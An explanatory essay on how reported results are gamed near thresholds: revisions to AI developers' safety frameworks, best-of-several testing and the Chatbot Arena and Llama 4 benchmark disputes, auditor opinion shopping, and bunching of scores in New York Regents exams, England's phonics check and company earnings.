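In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

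Comparing dated texts may not reveal an adjustment of this kind, because OpenAI can loosen the requirements without changing the wording. A reader has to look for the public acknowledgement, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. Under this clause and Anthropic's version 3.0, one careless developer could weaken the commitments of two others. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, so anyone judging its next release will need both the 2025 text and the new one.

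### Telling correction from convenience

Developers say they have to revise thresholds because the early ones were poorly specified, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards. If a model reached that level, Anthropic would instead test it further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

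In April 2026, Anthropic specified that "doubling the rate of progress" in its threshold for AI research referred to the capabilities of AI systems, not to researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. The original wording was ambiguous on both points, but both times Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to cross. Honest corrections should sometimes make a threshold easier to cross, as part of the change to the weapons threshold did.

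A correction is also easier to believe if the developer described the problem before it had a result that the correction would help. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic justified by saying the shorter one led to rushed testing. Anthropic also found that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the safety margin the policy required. It dropped the fixed margin, saying the science was too immature to support one. Both explanations are plausible, but in each case the company relaxed a requirement after failing to meet it.

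Because Anthropic listed these failures itself, readers can still hold it to the old rule. The same disclosure would help most when a model's result falls between the old and new thresholds, because that is the only case where the choice of threshold decides whether the model passes. If the developer reports the result under both thresholds, readers who prefer the old one can apply it without guessing why the developer changed it.

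## Counting the attempts behind a reported score

A developer that doesn't change the threshold can still get a false pass by testing a model repeatedly and reporting one result. A reader who knows the number of attempts can calculate how much difference they make.

Let q be the chance that a single attempt passes, so that the chance of a fail is 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, meaning that luck in one has no bearing on luck in another, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − q)^k. In every other case at least one attempt passes, so

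P(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

In an invented example, a model can answer 60 percent of a very large pool of questions, a test draws 200 of them, and the cutoff is 65 percent. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so passing requires a result about 1.44 standard errors above the model's true score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the model will pass in about 7.4 percent of attempts. With ten attempts, each on 200 new questions, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.926¹⁰, or about 54 percent.

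The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true score. Here the best of ten would average about 65.3 percent, so a developer that always reports its best of ten will report a pass more often than not. Each further attempt raises the average best score by less, and the best of 100 would average about 68.7 percent.

In a danger test, the developer would report the lowest score instead. Suppose a model can complete 60 percent of a pool of dangerous tasks, and it passes the safety review if it completes 55 percent or less of a sample of 200 tasks. A single attempt gives a false pass about 7.4 percent of the time. If the developer reports the lowest score from ten attempts, the model falsely passes about 54 percent of the time. That lowest score averages 54.7 percent.

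Reporting the best of several results misleads readers of a coding benchmark, but it can be appropriate in a test for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can also keep trying until something works. If a model breaks into a network in one attempt out of ten, an attacker who can use it for 20 independent attempts has about an 88 percent chance of getting in (1 − 0.9²⁰).

### When attempts share their luck

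Ten attempts at a benchmark rarely raise the best score as much as ten independent attempts would. Most benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, so if those questions happen to suit the model, they suit it on every run, and the developer can only take advantage of the variation between runs. A model that always gave the same answers would get the same score every time, so repeating the test wouldn't help its developer. Similar versions of one model also tend to get the same questions right, so testing several of them adds less than testing unrelated models would.

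Statisticians measure this shared luck with a correlation, ρ, which here runs from 0 (none of the luck is shared) to 1 (all of it is). Shared luck multiplies the average gain from picking the best score by √(1 − ρ), so the gain halves if ρ is 0.75. The best of ten then averages about 62.7 percent instead of 65.3, and the chance that at least one attempt passes falls from 54 percent to about 23 percent, which is still three times the chance for a single attempt.

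Repeating an evaluation on the same questions is also less useful as a check, because every run shares the luck of which questions were chosen. Ten runs on the same 200 questions might all score between 64 and 66 percent and seem to strongly confirm a score near 65, when the model's true score is 60 percent and those questions happened to be easy for it.

### Stopping early and choosing what to count

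A developer can get extra chances to pass within a single test. Suppose it checks the score after 100 of the 200 questions, stops if the model has reached 65 percent, and otherwise continues to the end. The model with a true score of 60 percent has about a 15 percent chance of passing at the halfway point, because a score based on fewer questions varies more. It also has a 2 to 3 percent chance of failing at halfway and passing at the end. The early check therefore raises the chance of a false pass from about 7 percent to about 18 percent, and readers couldn't tell this from a report that the model passed on 100 questions.

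The developer can also wait until after the test to decide what to count. Five ways of wording the prompt, three subsets of the questions and two scoring rules give 30 possible scores. These scores overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 30 independent attempts, but some will be higher than others. Changing the subset or the scoring rule doesn't require running the model again.

Dropping questions is an especially effective way to raise a score. A model with 120 right answers out of 200 scores 60 percent. If the developer blames 16 of the 80 wrong answers on bad questions and removes those questions, the score rises to 120/184, or 65.2 percent. All 16 questions may be bad, but a developer who checks only the wrong answers will miss the bad questions that the model was marked right on, such as those where the model made the same mistake as the answer key.

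### Checking only the unwelcome answers

One-sided re-checking, the flaw in New York's old rule on re-marking exams just below the pass mark, can also distort the verdict of a panel of judges. In an example with invented numbers, a developer asks 16 researchers whether its new model has crossed a danger threshold. Each has a 30 percent chance of saying yes, so on average 4.8 of them do. The developer then asks only the researchers who said yes whether they are sure, and half of them retract, which leaves an average of 2.4.

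Now suppose the developer also goes back to the other 11.2 judges, and a fifth of them become worried. That adds 2.2 warnings and brings the total to about 4.6, almost the same as at the start, because a fifth of the larger group is nearly as many judges as half of the smaller one. By questioning only the worried judges, the developer halves the number of warnings even though the panel's overall opinion has hardly changed.

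The second conversation may well improve individual answers, for instance if some judges had misread the question, but the judges who answered "under the line" may have misread it too. The follow-up questions in Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 raise a similar concern.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about repeated attempts in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. The site ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor i a strength πᵢ and puts its chance of beating competitor j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the site's points scale, which resembles the one used in chess, a model with a 100-point lead beats its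 opponent about 64 percent of the time. The site has no official pass mark, but companies advertise high scores when they launch a model.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They became suspicious when the site seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models less often than its commercial rivals. When they asked the organisers, they learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model.

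To count these versions, the researchers collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and one to Reka, a start-up. Amazon also had one of the highest counts. Cohere had four, which the researchers had submitted for their own experiments, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. A model can be wrong about who made it, so the counts are approximate. The period also included the run-up to Meta's launch of Llama 4, which may make Meta look more unusual than it would over a whole year.

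A company could publish the score of the version it preferred and withdraw the rest. Singh and colleagues argue that this breaks the Bradley–Terry method's assumption that the votes are a fair sample of how a model performs. If chance affects the scores at all, the highest of two or more scores will be higher on average than a single score.

The size of the advantage is much less certain. The researchers simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of versions grew. They report one result in their summary and another in their account of the simulation, and Arena, the site's operator, gave a third in its reply.

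| Estimate | Private versions tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | about 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, account of the simulation | 20 | about 50 |
| Arena's reply | 50, after 3,000 votes | about 11 |

The first two rows cannot both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions should raise the gain. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from twenty versions requires about 27. This supports Arena's main objection that the researchers picked the spread arbitrarily and that the spread determined the result. The 100-point figure is therefore poor evidence of what any company gained.

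These estimates probably differ from Arena's partly because they measure different things. The simulated versions differed in quality, so picking the highest scorer also tended to pick a better model. Arena's 11-point estimate appears to cover only the gain from luck, which Arena said would fade as new users voted. Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best version. This defence is fair if the company releases the version it tested, and if what pleases voters on the site also serves users elsewhere.

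The researchers also ran an experiment on the live site in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their margins of error overlapped. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, and if those are 95 percent margins, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the researchers already knew that the copies were equally good. They wanted to show that a company could use this noise to its advantage by submitting one model twice and keeping the higher score. Because the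 experiment used only two copies, it shows that the method can work but doesn't give a reliable estimate of the average gain.

Private testing also benefited companies by showing them the prompts that users sent to their models. By running three versions instead of one, the researchers increased their share of the prompts from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. About 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

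To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. The copy trained without any data from the site won 23.5 percent of its comparisons with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, while the copy that got 70 percent of its training data there won 49.9 percent. The second copy scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark (65.9 percent, compared with 66.5), which suggests that it had learned to do well on tests like ArenaHard without becoming more capable overall. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test on which another AI model, not a human, picks the winner, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard.

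The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the system had room for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple versions, so its earlier policy had evidently not made this clear.

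Singh and colleagues accused a few leading laboratories of deliberately gaming the scores. The researchers could count the private versions but could not see the final scores, so they had no way to show that a particular company had published its luckiest result.

### What the leaderboard changed

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a strict limit on how many versions a provider could test, such as three at a time. Arena at first offered to label a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

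In September, LMArena (2025) extended the label, now "preliminary", to any model that had collected votes anonymously before its release, but required only "enough" new votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required a company that offered a model on the site shortly before its general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions were identical. Arena would remove the model from the leaderboard if they differed. Once testing of a public model had begun, nobody could stop it, and Arena would publish the score.

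These changes solve part of the problem. Companies can no longer stop the test of a public model when it is going badly, and if a model was chosen for its high early score, new votes reduce the part of that score that came from luck. Arena has not specified in the policy whether it eventually discards the early votes. If it keeps them, an 11-point gain from luck in the first 3,000 votes would shrink to about 5.5 points after another 3,000.

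Arena has still not met the researchers' main request. Its latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows providers to test several private versions and withdraw any of them. Readers of the leaderboard cannot tell how many versions a company tried before a new model was listed.

### Llama 4

Meta released the models Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for Maverick and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

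The leaderboard's operator said in a public statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what the operator expected of providers. The operator released more than 2,000 battles for the public to inspect and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. The AI news site The Decoder (2025) reported that this version ranked 32nd a week after the launch, but cautioned that the differences between models were often marginal.

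Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the submitted model's name. But a reader of the announcement could not tell how much worse the downloadable version would do, and the score appeared in a sentence praising Maverick's value for money.

There was also a rumour that Meta had deliberately trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied it. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) later quoted.

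In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

LeCun's statement and Al-Dahle's denial can both be true, because they concern different acts. A company can avoid training its models on the test questions and still choose a different model for each test. Suppose version A scores 70 on coding and 50 on conversation, and version B scores 50 on coding and 70 on conversation. A table showing 70 for both tests would contain two accurate scores, but neither version achieves both.

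LeCun's admission is more credible because he was a senior insider and it embarrassed the company he was leaving. But he was also about to start a rival company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* pointed out that he had recently claimed almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta itself later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores.

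Meta's own announcement shows that the leaderboard score belonged to another version. The evidence that the practice extended to other benchmarks is mainly LeCun's remark and Kahn's report. No published evidence shows how Meta chose the version that scored 1417, so it is unknown whether it was the best of the 27 private versions Singh and colleagues had counted.

### Opinion shopping

Accountants call it opinion shopping when a company replaces an auditor who is about to give an unfavourable opinion on its accounts with one who is less likely to. Often the company is trying to avoid a going-concern opinion, the auditor's warning that the company may not survive the coming year. A company cannot easily ask ten auditors for an opinion and publish only the most favourable one.

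Comparing the opinions that companies received before and after changing auditor can hide any benefit of switching, because companies that switch are often in trouble and might have received a bad opinion from anyone. Early studies made this comparison and found no improvement. Suppose 100 struggling companies all received a warning last year, and 80 would receive one again if they kept their auditors. They all switch, and 60 receive one. Switching looks useless because most of them still have a warning, but it has spared 20 companies from getting one.

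In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), a study of British companies, the accounting researcher Clive Lennox developed a way to estimate the missing comparison.

The method has three steps:

1. Use the records of many companies to estimate how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depends on a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it has changed auditor.
2. Calculate two chances for each company, one if it keeps its auditor and one if it switches.
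3. Check whether companies tend to make the choice with the lower chance of an unfavourable opinion.

For example, a company might have a 40 percent chance of a bad opinion if it stays and 25 percent if it switches, while another has 10 percent if it stays and 15 percent if it switches. If companies like the first usually switch and companies like the second usually stay, they are probably taking the expected opinion into account.

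Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied this approach to American companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998, and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of the dismissals. Those dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than the others. The timing supports his interpretation, since a company can better predict its auditor's conclusion as the audit nears its end.

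The estimates depend on how well the first step captures what auditors know. If a company improves in a way the data miss and then changes auditor, it may deserve its better opinion, but the method could mistake this for shopping. A company may also switch to an auditor who understands its business better. In *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, Chen, Francis and Hou (2017) found that American companies avoided going-concern opinions by moving to another office of the same audit firm, and they allowed that either better information or opportunism could explain this.

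The companies' later outcomes help to distinguish the two explanations. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion and Subsequent Audit Quality* applied Lennox's method to financially distressed companies. Among companies that later collapsed, auditors more often failed to warn about those that had shopped for opinions, and the difference was most noticeable among companies that had switched auditors. If switching had mainly brought in better-informed auditors, they should have missed fewer collapses.

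In that study, keeping a lenient auditor can also count as shopping. In a summary of the research, the American Accounting Association reported that most companies in the sample had shopped. This is weaker evidence of deliberate shopping than it seems, because a company choosing between two options will often get the more lenient one by chance. As with the Regents scores, the pattern across many companies is better evidence than any one company's choice.

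### Disclosing, correcting and confirming

The simplest remedy is for whoever reports a result to disclose every attempt. For an AI model, that means listing each version tested, each prompt and scoring rule tried, any questions removed, the rule for stopping, and all the scores. Readers can then see whether a score of 65 came from a single test or was the highest of ten. But a developer testing on its own computers can leave attempts out. A leaderboard operator is better placed to publish a complete count, because it runs the tests itself.

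A reader who knows the number of attempts can correct for it by requiring a higher score. In the example at the start of this section, a model with a true score of 60 percent had a 7.4 percent chance of reaching 65 in one attempt. To keep that chance the same for the best of ten independent attempts, the cutoff must rise to about 68.4 percent. If the attempts' scores are strongly correlated, this higher cutoff will fail some models that deserve to pass. The reader could instead average all ten scores. If each attempt uses new questions, the average has a standard error of only 1.1 points, so a model with a true score of 60 percent would almost never average 65.

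The third remedy works even when nobody knows how many attempts there were. The developer fixes the model, prompt and scoring rule, then runs one final test on questions it did not use to choose them. The model with a true score of 60 percent passes this test about 7.4 percent of the time, however many attempts came before. A model with a true score of 70 percent passes about 94 percent of the time, so the rule rarely blocks a model that good.

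The final test needs new questions, because a model chosen for its luck on the old ones would be lucky on them again. The developer also has to accept the result. If it can adjust the prompt and retest after failing, the final test becomes one more attempt and the original formula applies again. In a danger test, new tasks remove the benefit of picking the lowest score, but a model tested twice without proper tools can still score low both times.

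## Looking for results that pile up just past the cutoff

Outsiders often cannot find out how many times an organisation ran a test, or whether anyone changed a mark afterwards. But when many people have taken the same test, the pattern of results may show signs of this. If the pass mark is 65, a history paper marked 65 looks the same whether the pupil earned the mark or a teacher raised it from 64. Among 100,000 papers, though, widespread raising leaves too few at 64 and too many at 65. Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of results just past a threshold and a shortage just short of it.

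### Estimating how many results moved

To measure bunching, a researcher needs to know how many papers would have received each mark if nobody had interfered. Nobody can observe that, so the researcher estimates it from the marks that were too far from the cutoff to be worth changing:

1. Count the papers at each mark.
2. Set aside the marks around the cutoff that someone could plausibly have changed, and the marks they would have been changed to.
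3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining counts.
4. Extend the curve across the gap to get an expected count for each mark.
5. Compare the expected counts with the real ones.

In an invented exam with a pass mark of 65, teachers sometimes lift a paper by up to five marks, always to exactly 65. The counts might look like this:

| Mark | Expected from the curve | Seen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
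| 60 | 480 | 380 | −100 |
| 61 | 490 | 350 | −140 |
| 62 | 500 | 310 | −190 |
| 63 | 510 | 250 | −260 |
| 64 | 520 | 210 | −310 |
| 65 | 530 | 1,530 | +1,000 |

The curve predicts 2,500 papers in the five marks below the cutoff, but there are only 1,500. The other 1,000, or 40 percent of the expected number, appear at 65 instead. It matters that the shortage and the excess are about equal, because if 1,000 papers were missing below the cutoff and there were no extra ones above it, a better guess would be that some weak pupils had missed the exam.

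Without the second step, the lifted papers would pull the fitted curve towards them and make the bunching look smaller. The result also depends on the choice of curve. A curve that fitted the outer marks just as well but put only 2,300 papers below the cutoff would give an estimate of 800 lifted papers, or 35 percent. One that put 2,700 papers there would give 1,200, or 44 percent. The estimate is most reliable when the gap is narrow and there is plenty of data on both sides of it.

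The method detects inflated scores only when the inflation is concentrated around the cutoff. If teachers gave every paper three extra marks, the whole distribution would shift up and leave no gap.

### McCrary's density test

A simpler question is whether the distribution jumps at the threshold at all. The economist Justin McCrary (2008) devised the best-known test, in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. The researcher sorts the results into narrow bands, none of which straddles the threshold, and fits a smooth line to the bands on each side separately, giving the nearest bands the most weight. Each line ends at the threshold at some height. The test compares the two heights, f₋ just below and f₊ just above, by taking the logarithm of their ratio:

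θ = ln(f₊/f₋)

If there is no jump, θ is close to zero. Its standard error is roughly √(4.8 × (1/N₋ + 1/N₊)), where N₋ and N₊ are the numbers of results that the researcher uses on each side. With 300 results below and 450 above, and heights in the same proportion, θ is 0.41 and the standard error is 0.16. The jump is then about 2.5 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. With 30 and 45 results, θ is the same but the standard error is 0.52, so the jump could easily be due to chance.

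The test assumes that the distribution would be smooth without interference. It also assumes that people push results mostly in one direction. If some markers lifted exam papers over the line and others pushed equally many under it, the counts on each side would not change. The test works best on measures that can take almost any value, such as profits or vote shares. An exam with whole-number marks may have too few distinct values near the cutoff to tell a jump from a steep slope.

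When McCrary tried the test on American politics, he found no jump at 50 percent in the vote shares of candidates for the House of Representatives, but a large one in House votes on bills, where narrow wins greatly outnumbered narrow defeats. The votes were counted correctly, but party leaders know roughly how members will vote, and they can bargain for the last few supporters or put off a vote they would lose. A jump is therefore evidence that somebody could control which side of the line a result fell on, but it doesn't show whether they did so dishonestly.

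### The Regents exams

Dee and colleagues had unusually good data for this kind of estimate. Their main sample covers about 1.63 million core exams that 514,632 New York City pupils took from 2003–04 to 2009–10, when schools still marked their own pupils' papers.

The researchers first removed some spikes unrelated to cheating. They used only each pupil's first attempt at a subject, because pupils who fail may retake the exam until they pass and then stop, which produces a cluster of passing scores even without cheating. They also adjusted for the charts that convert points earned into final scores. On one biology exam in June 2004, two point totals both converted to 77, so 1,820 pupils scored 77, while 915 scored 76 and 917 scored 78.

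In most bunching studies, the researcher has to work out from the data how far people move their results. In New York, the range was known in advance from the re-marking rule for maths and science. The rule covered scores from 60 to 64, and many principals also chose to have papers from 50 to 54 re-marked, because 55 was then enough for the lowest diploma. Dee and colleagues treated these as the scores teachers might raise. In maths and science, a teacher could usually add just enough points to reach exactly 65, but one more point on an English essay typically added four to the final score, so a 63 became a 67.

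The researchers estimated the expected counts by fitting a sixth-degree polynomial, a curve that can bend several times, for each subject and exam date. They averaged the shortage below each cutoff and the excess above it, since each is an imperfect measure of the number of lifted papers. They estimated that teachers had lifted 5.7 percent of all core exams over a cutoff, and 43.9 percent of the papers within the range where lifting was possible. Because there were so many papers, the standard error of the second figure is only 0.13 percentage points. It accounts for chance variation but not for error from a badly chosen curve, although modest changes to the curve made little difference.

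Dee and colleagues argued against the innocent explanation that one-sided re-marking let some papers through by luck. Honest re-marking would also have pushed some papers down, creating an excess just below 50, but there was none. In maths and science, almost all the extra papers sat at exactly 55 and 65, although honest corrections would have scattered them over several marks.

Scores on the English exams suggest that teachers changed ratings to get papers to the passing score of 65. One more essay point raises a 61 to 65 and a 64 to 68, but it raises a 60 only to 64, which still fails. If teachers were simply correcting mistakes, some papers would have moved from 60 to 64, making the shortage of papers at 64 smaller than at 61, 62 and 63. If anything, it was larger. Teachers apparently left 60s alone because they would have had to change two essay ratings to make them pass.

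New York's tests for younger children also had important cutoffs, but the state marked them centrally, and the distribution of their scores was smooth across the pass mark. The June 2001 Regents chemistry exam had only multiple-choice questions, and its scores still bunched at 55 and 65, though less than on comparable exams. Lenient marking of borderline essays cannot explain that bunching.

### How the bunching ended

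In February 2011, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the state's scores, and the New York Times followed with its own. A state official admitted that the department had known about the anomalies for some time. In May, the Board of Regents banned the re-marking of papers just below the cutoffs. It then barred teachers from marking their own pupils' exams from January 2013, and New York City tried out central marking in some schools a year early. The table gives the estimated share of papers in the range around 65 whose scores teachers raised.

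| June exams | Schools that joined the trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, with central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, with central marking everywhere | none detectable | none detectable |

The 2010 figures are higher than the 43.9 percent average partly because that average includes the 55 cutoff. By 2010, the 55 cutoff hardly mattered and the 65 cutoff mattered more than before.

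The 2012 comparison is especially persuasive because pupils in both groups of schools sat the same exams under the same ban, and pupils in the trial schools had similar earlier scores to the rest. The bunching disappeared only where people from outside the school marked the exams. New York never tried central marking without the ban, so nobody knows whether central marking alone would have been enough.

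### Why the teachers did it

Dee and colleagues found little evidence that teachers lifted scores because their schools were under pressure to show results. In 2001 and 2002, before either the federal or the city accountability system applied, teachers lifted an estimated 60.0 percent of the papers in range. Between 2008 and 2010, with both systems running, they lifted 42.4 percent. Schools that had missed their federal targets lifted nearly the same share as schools that had met them (44.1 and 43.8 percent).

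Bonuses made no visible difference either. In an experiment that ran from 2007 to 2010, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for results that included Regents pass rates. Teachers at those schools lifted 41.3 percent of papers in range, compared with 44.2 percent at schools in the control group. Teachers also lifted 37.3 percent of near misses on optional exams such as physics and advanced maths, so they were not only trying to get pupils a basic diploma.

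The researchers conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that doing so had become a norm. They reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations, and they allow that a more specific cause might still emerge. But the bunching did follow particular groups of teachers. A school's share of lifted papers in a subject largely carried over from one three-year period to the next if all the subject's teachers stayed, but the earlier share barely predicted the later one if all of them had been replaced. Schools also varied, with about 24 percent of papers in range lifted at the tenth percentile and 56 percent at the ninetieth.

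If sympathy was the main motive, it was uneven. Pupils with many absences or a record of bad behaviour were less likely to have a score just below the cutoff raised.

### What a lifted mark did for the pupil

Dee and colleagues compared pupils who scored around 65 before and after the reforms, and used pupils with higher scores to allow for other changes over the same years. After the reforms, the share of pupils scoring around 65 who passed at the first attempt fell by about 27 percentage points. Dividing the change in any later outcome by that 27-point fall gives the effect of one lifted mark. Comparing pupils with lifted marks to pupils without them would be misleading, even if the data showed which pupils they were, because teachers may have lifted the marks of pupils they expected to do well.

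By this estimate, having a mark raised increased a pupil's chance of graduating from high school by 16.7 percentage points. The method assumes that nothing else changed in 2011 that affected only pupils near the cutoff. It also cannot measure any effect of employers coming to trust the diploma less.

The same lifted mark reduced a pupil's chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 percentage points. This may be because pupils whose algebra marks were lifted went on to the next course without a second chance to learn algebra. After the reforms, most pupils who failed retook the exam and passed within two years, and some scored well above 65, so they had evidently learned more in between. Lifting marks helped pupils who might otherwise have dropped out, but it held back some who would have stayed anyway.

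These figures come from the article published in 2019. In their 2016 working paper, Dee and colleagues estimated a larger gain in graduation (21.9 percentage points) and a loss of 11.0 points for the advanced diploma. They described the loss as a 50 percent fall in the working paper and a 27 percent fall in the article, but most of that difference comes from different base rates, since the two estimates in percentage points are close.

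The two versions differ more on fairness. The working paper calls the effects highly inequitable, partly because Black and Hispanic pupils near a cutoff were less likely than others there to have their marks lifted. The article plays this down and says such gaps largely disappear among pupils with similar scores, although its detailed results still show that Black and Hispanic pupils had their marks lifted somewhat less often. Both versions report the same central finding, that teachers lifted about two in five near misses.

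### England's phonics check

England's phonics check is a way to test what happens when markers do not know the cutoff. Since 2012, six-year-olds have taken the check by reading 40 words aloud to a teacher, who records how many they read correctly. Half the words are invented, such as "strom". In the first two years, teachers knew beforehand that the pass mark was 32.

About 580,000 children took the check in 2012. In a report on the results, the Department for Education found that 7 percent had scored exactly 32, the pass mark, and just under 2 percent had scored 31. The Department thought teachers might have given borderline children the benefit of the doubt, consciously or not.

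It then used two methods to estimate what the pass rate of 58 percent would have been without the spike. Removing the marks around the cutoff and drawing a smooth line across the gap, as in the Regents study, gave 54 percent, which would mean teachers lifted about 23,000 children over the cutoff. Predicting each borderline child's result from characteristics such as earlier attainment gave 46 percent.

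The Department considered the second method more robust, but that method counted a child as passing only if the predicted chance of passing was above 50 percent. If 100 borderline children each have a 45 percent chance, about 45 of them should pass, but this rule counts none. The estimate of 54 percent is probably closer to the true figure, though the Department warned that it too rested on several assumptions.

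In 2014, the government stopped telling schools the pass mark for the phonics screening check until after the check. The mark stayed at 32, but the spike in scores there disappeared, according to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2014). The children still read to their own teachers, so the most likely explanation is that the teachers no longer knew which scores to raise.

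The pass rate nevertheless rose that year, from 69 to 74 percent. Children may have been reading better. Teachers who were unsure of the cutoff may also have marked a little generously over a wider range of scores, which would raise the pass rate without leaving a spike. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the published totals.

The pass mark was also hard to keep secret because it did not change. In June 2016, Tes (2016) reported that it was 32 for the fifth year running. That September, the Department for Education acknowledged in *Phonics screening check and Key stage 1 assessments in England, 2016* (2016) that the mark was predictable because it had stayed the same. Whittaker, in *Phonics check needs rethink after data shows ‘something dodgy’*, reported that the 2016 results again rose steeply around 32, though less steeply than in the first two years. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist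 at Oxford, told him that teachers clearly disliked sorting children into passes and fails, perhaps because the label might hurt the child or the results might count against the teacher.

The pass mark finally changed in 2026, from 32 to 31, according to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment*. The change created a natural experiment. If teachers were still aiming at 32, there would be a spike one mark above the real cutoff, which nothing that happens at the cutoff itself could explain. The national pass rate rose from 80 to 82 percent, but detecting such a spike requires the number of children at each mark.

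### Small profits and small losses

The longest-running argument about bunching is over company accounts. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (1997), the accounting researchers David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev looked at the yearly profits of American companies from 1976 to 1994. They divided each company's profit by its stock-market value to compare large companies with small ones, then sorted the results into narrow bands. In a smooth distribution, each band would hold about as many companies as the average of its two neighbours. The band just below zero held far fewer companies than this, and the band just above zero held more.

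Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30 to 44 percent of companies heading for a small loss had managed their accounts to report a profit. This is close to the Regents estimate, but managing accounts is not always clearly misreporting. A manager who turns a small loss into a small profit by inventing a sale is plainly reporting falsely, but a manager can also do it by choosing an optimistic but permitted estimate of bad debts or by putting off an advertising campaign until January.

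Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton objected that the method itself might create the gap. Their paper, *Earnings Management? The Shapes of the Frequency Distributions of Earnings Metrics Are Not Evidence Ipso Facto* (2005), pointed first to the scaling, which divides earnings by share price. Investors usually value a loss-making company less than a profitable one. Suppose one company earns a cent per share and its shares cost $10, while another loses a cent per share and its shares cost $1.25. The first has a scaled profit of 0.001 and the second a scaled loss of 0.008. If the bands are 0.005 wide, the first company falls in the band just above zero and the second falls in the second band below zero. Enough pairs like this would empty the band just below zero even if no one manipulated the accounts.

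Durtschi and Easton's second objection was that the sample excluded a larger share of small losses than of small profits. Researchers need a company's share price at the start of the year to scale its profit, so they dropped companies without one, and companies with small losses lacked a price more often. When Durtschi and Easton plotted plain earnings per share, they found no shortage of small losses.

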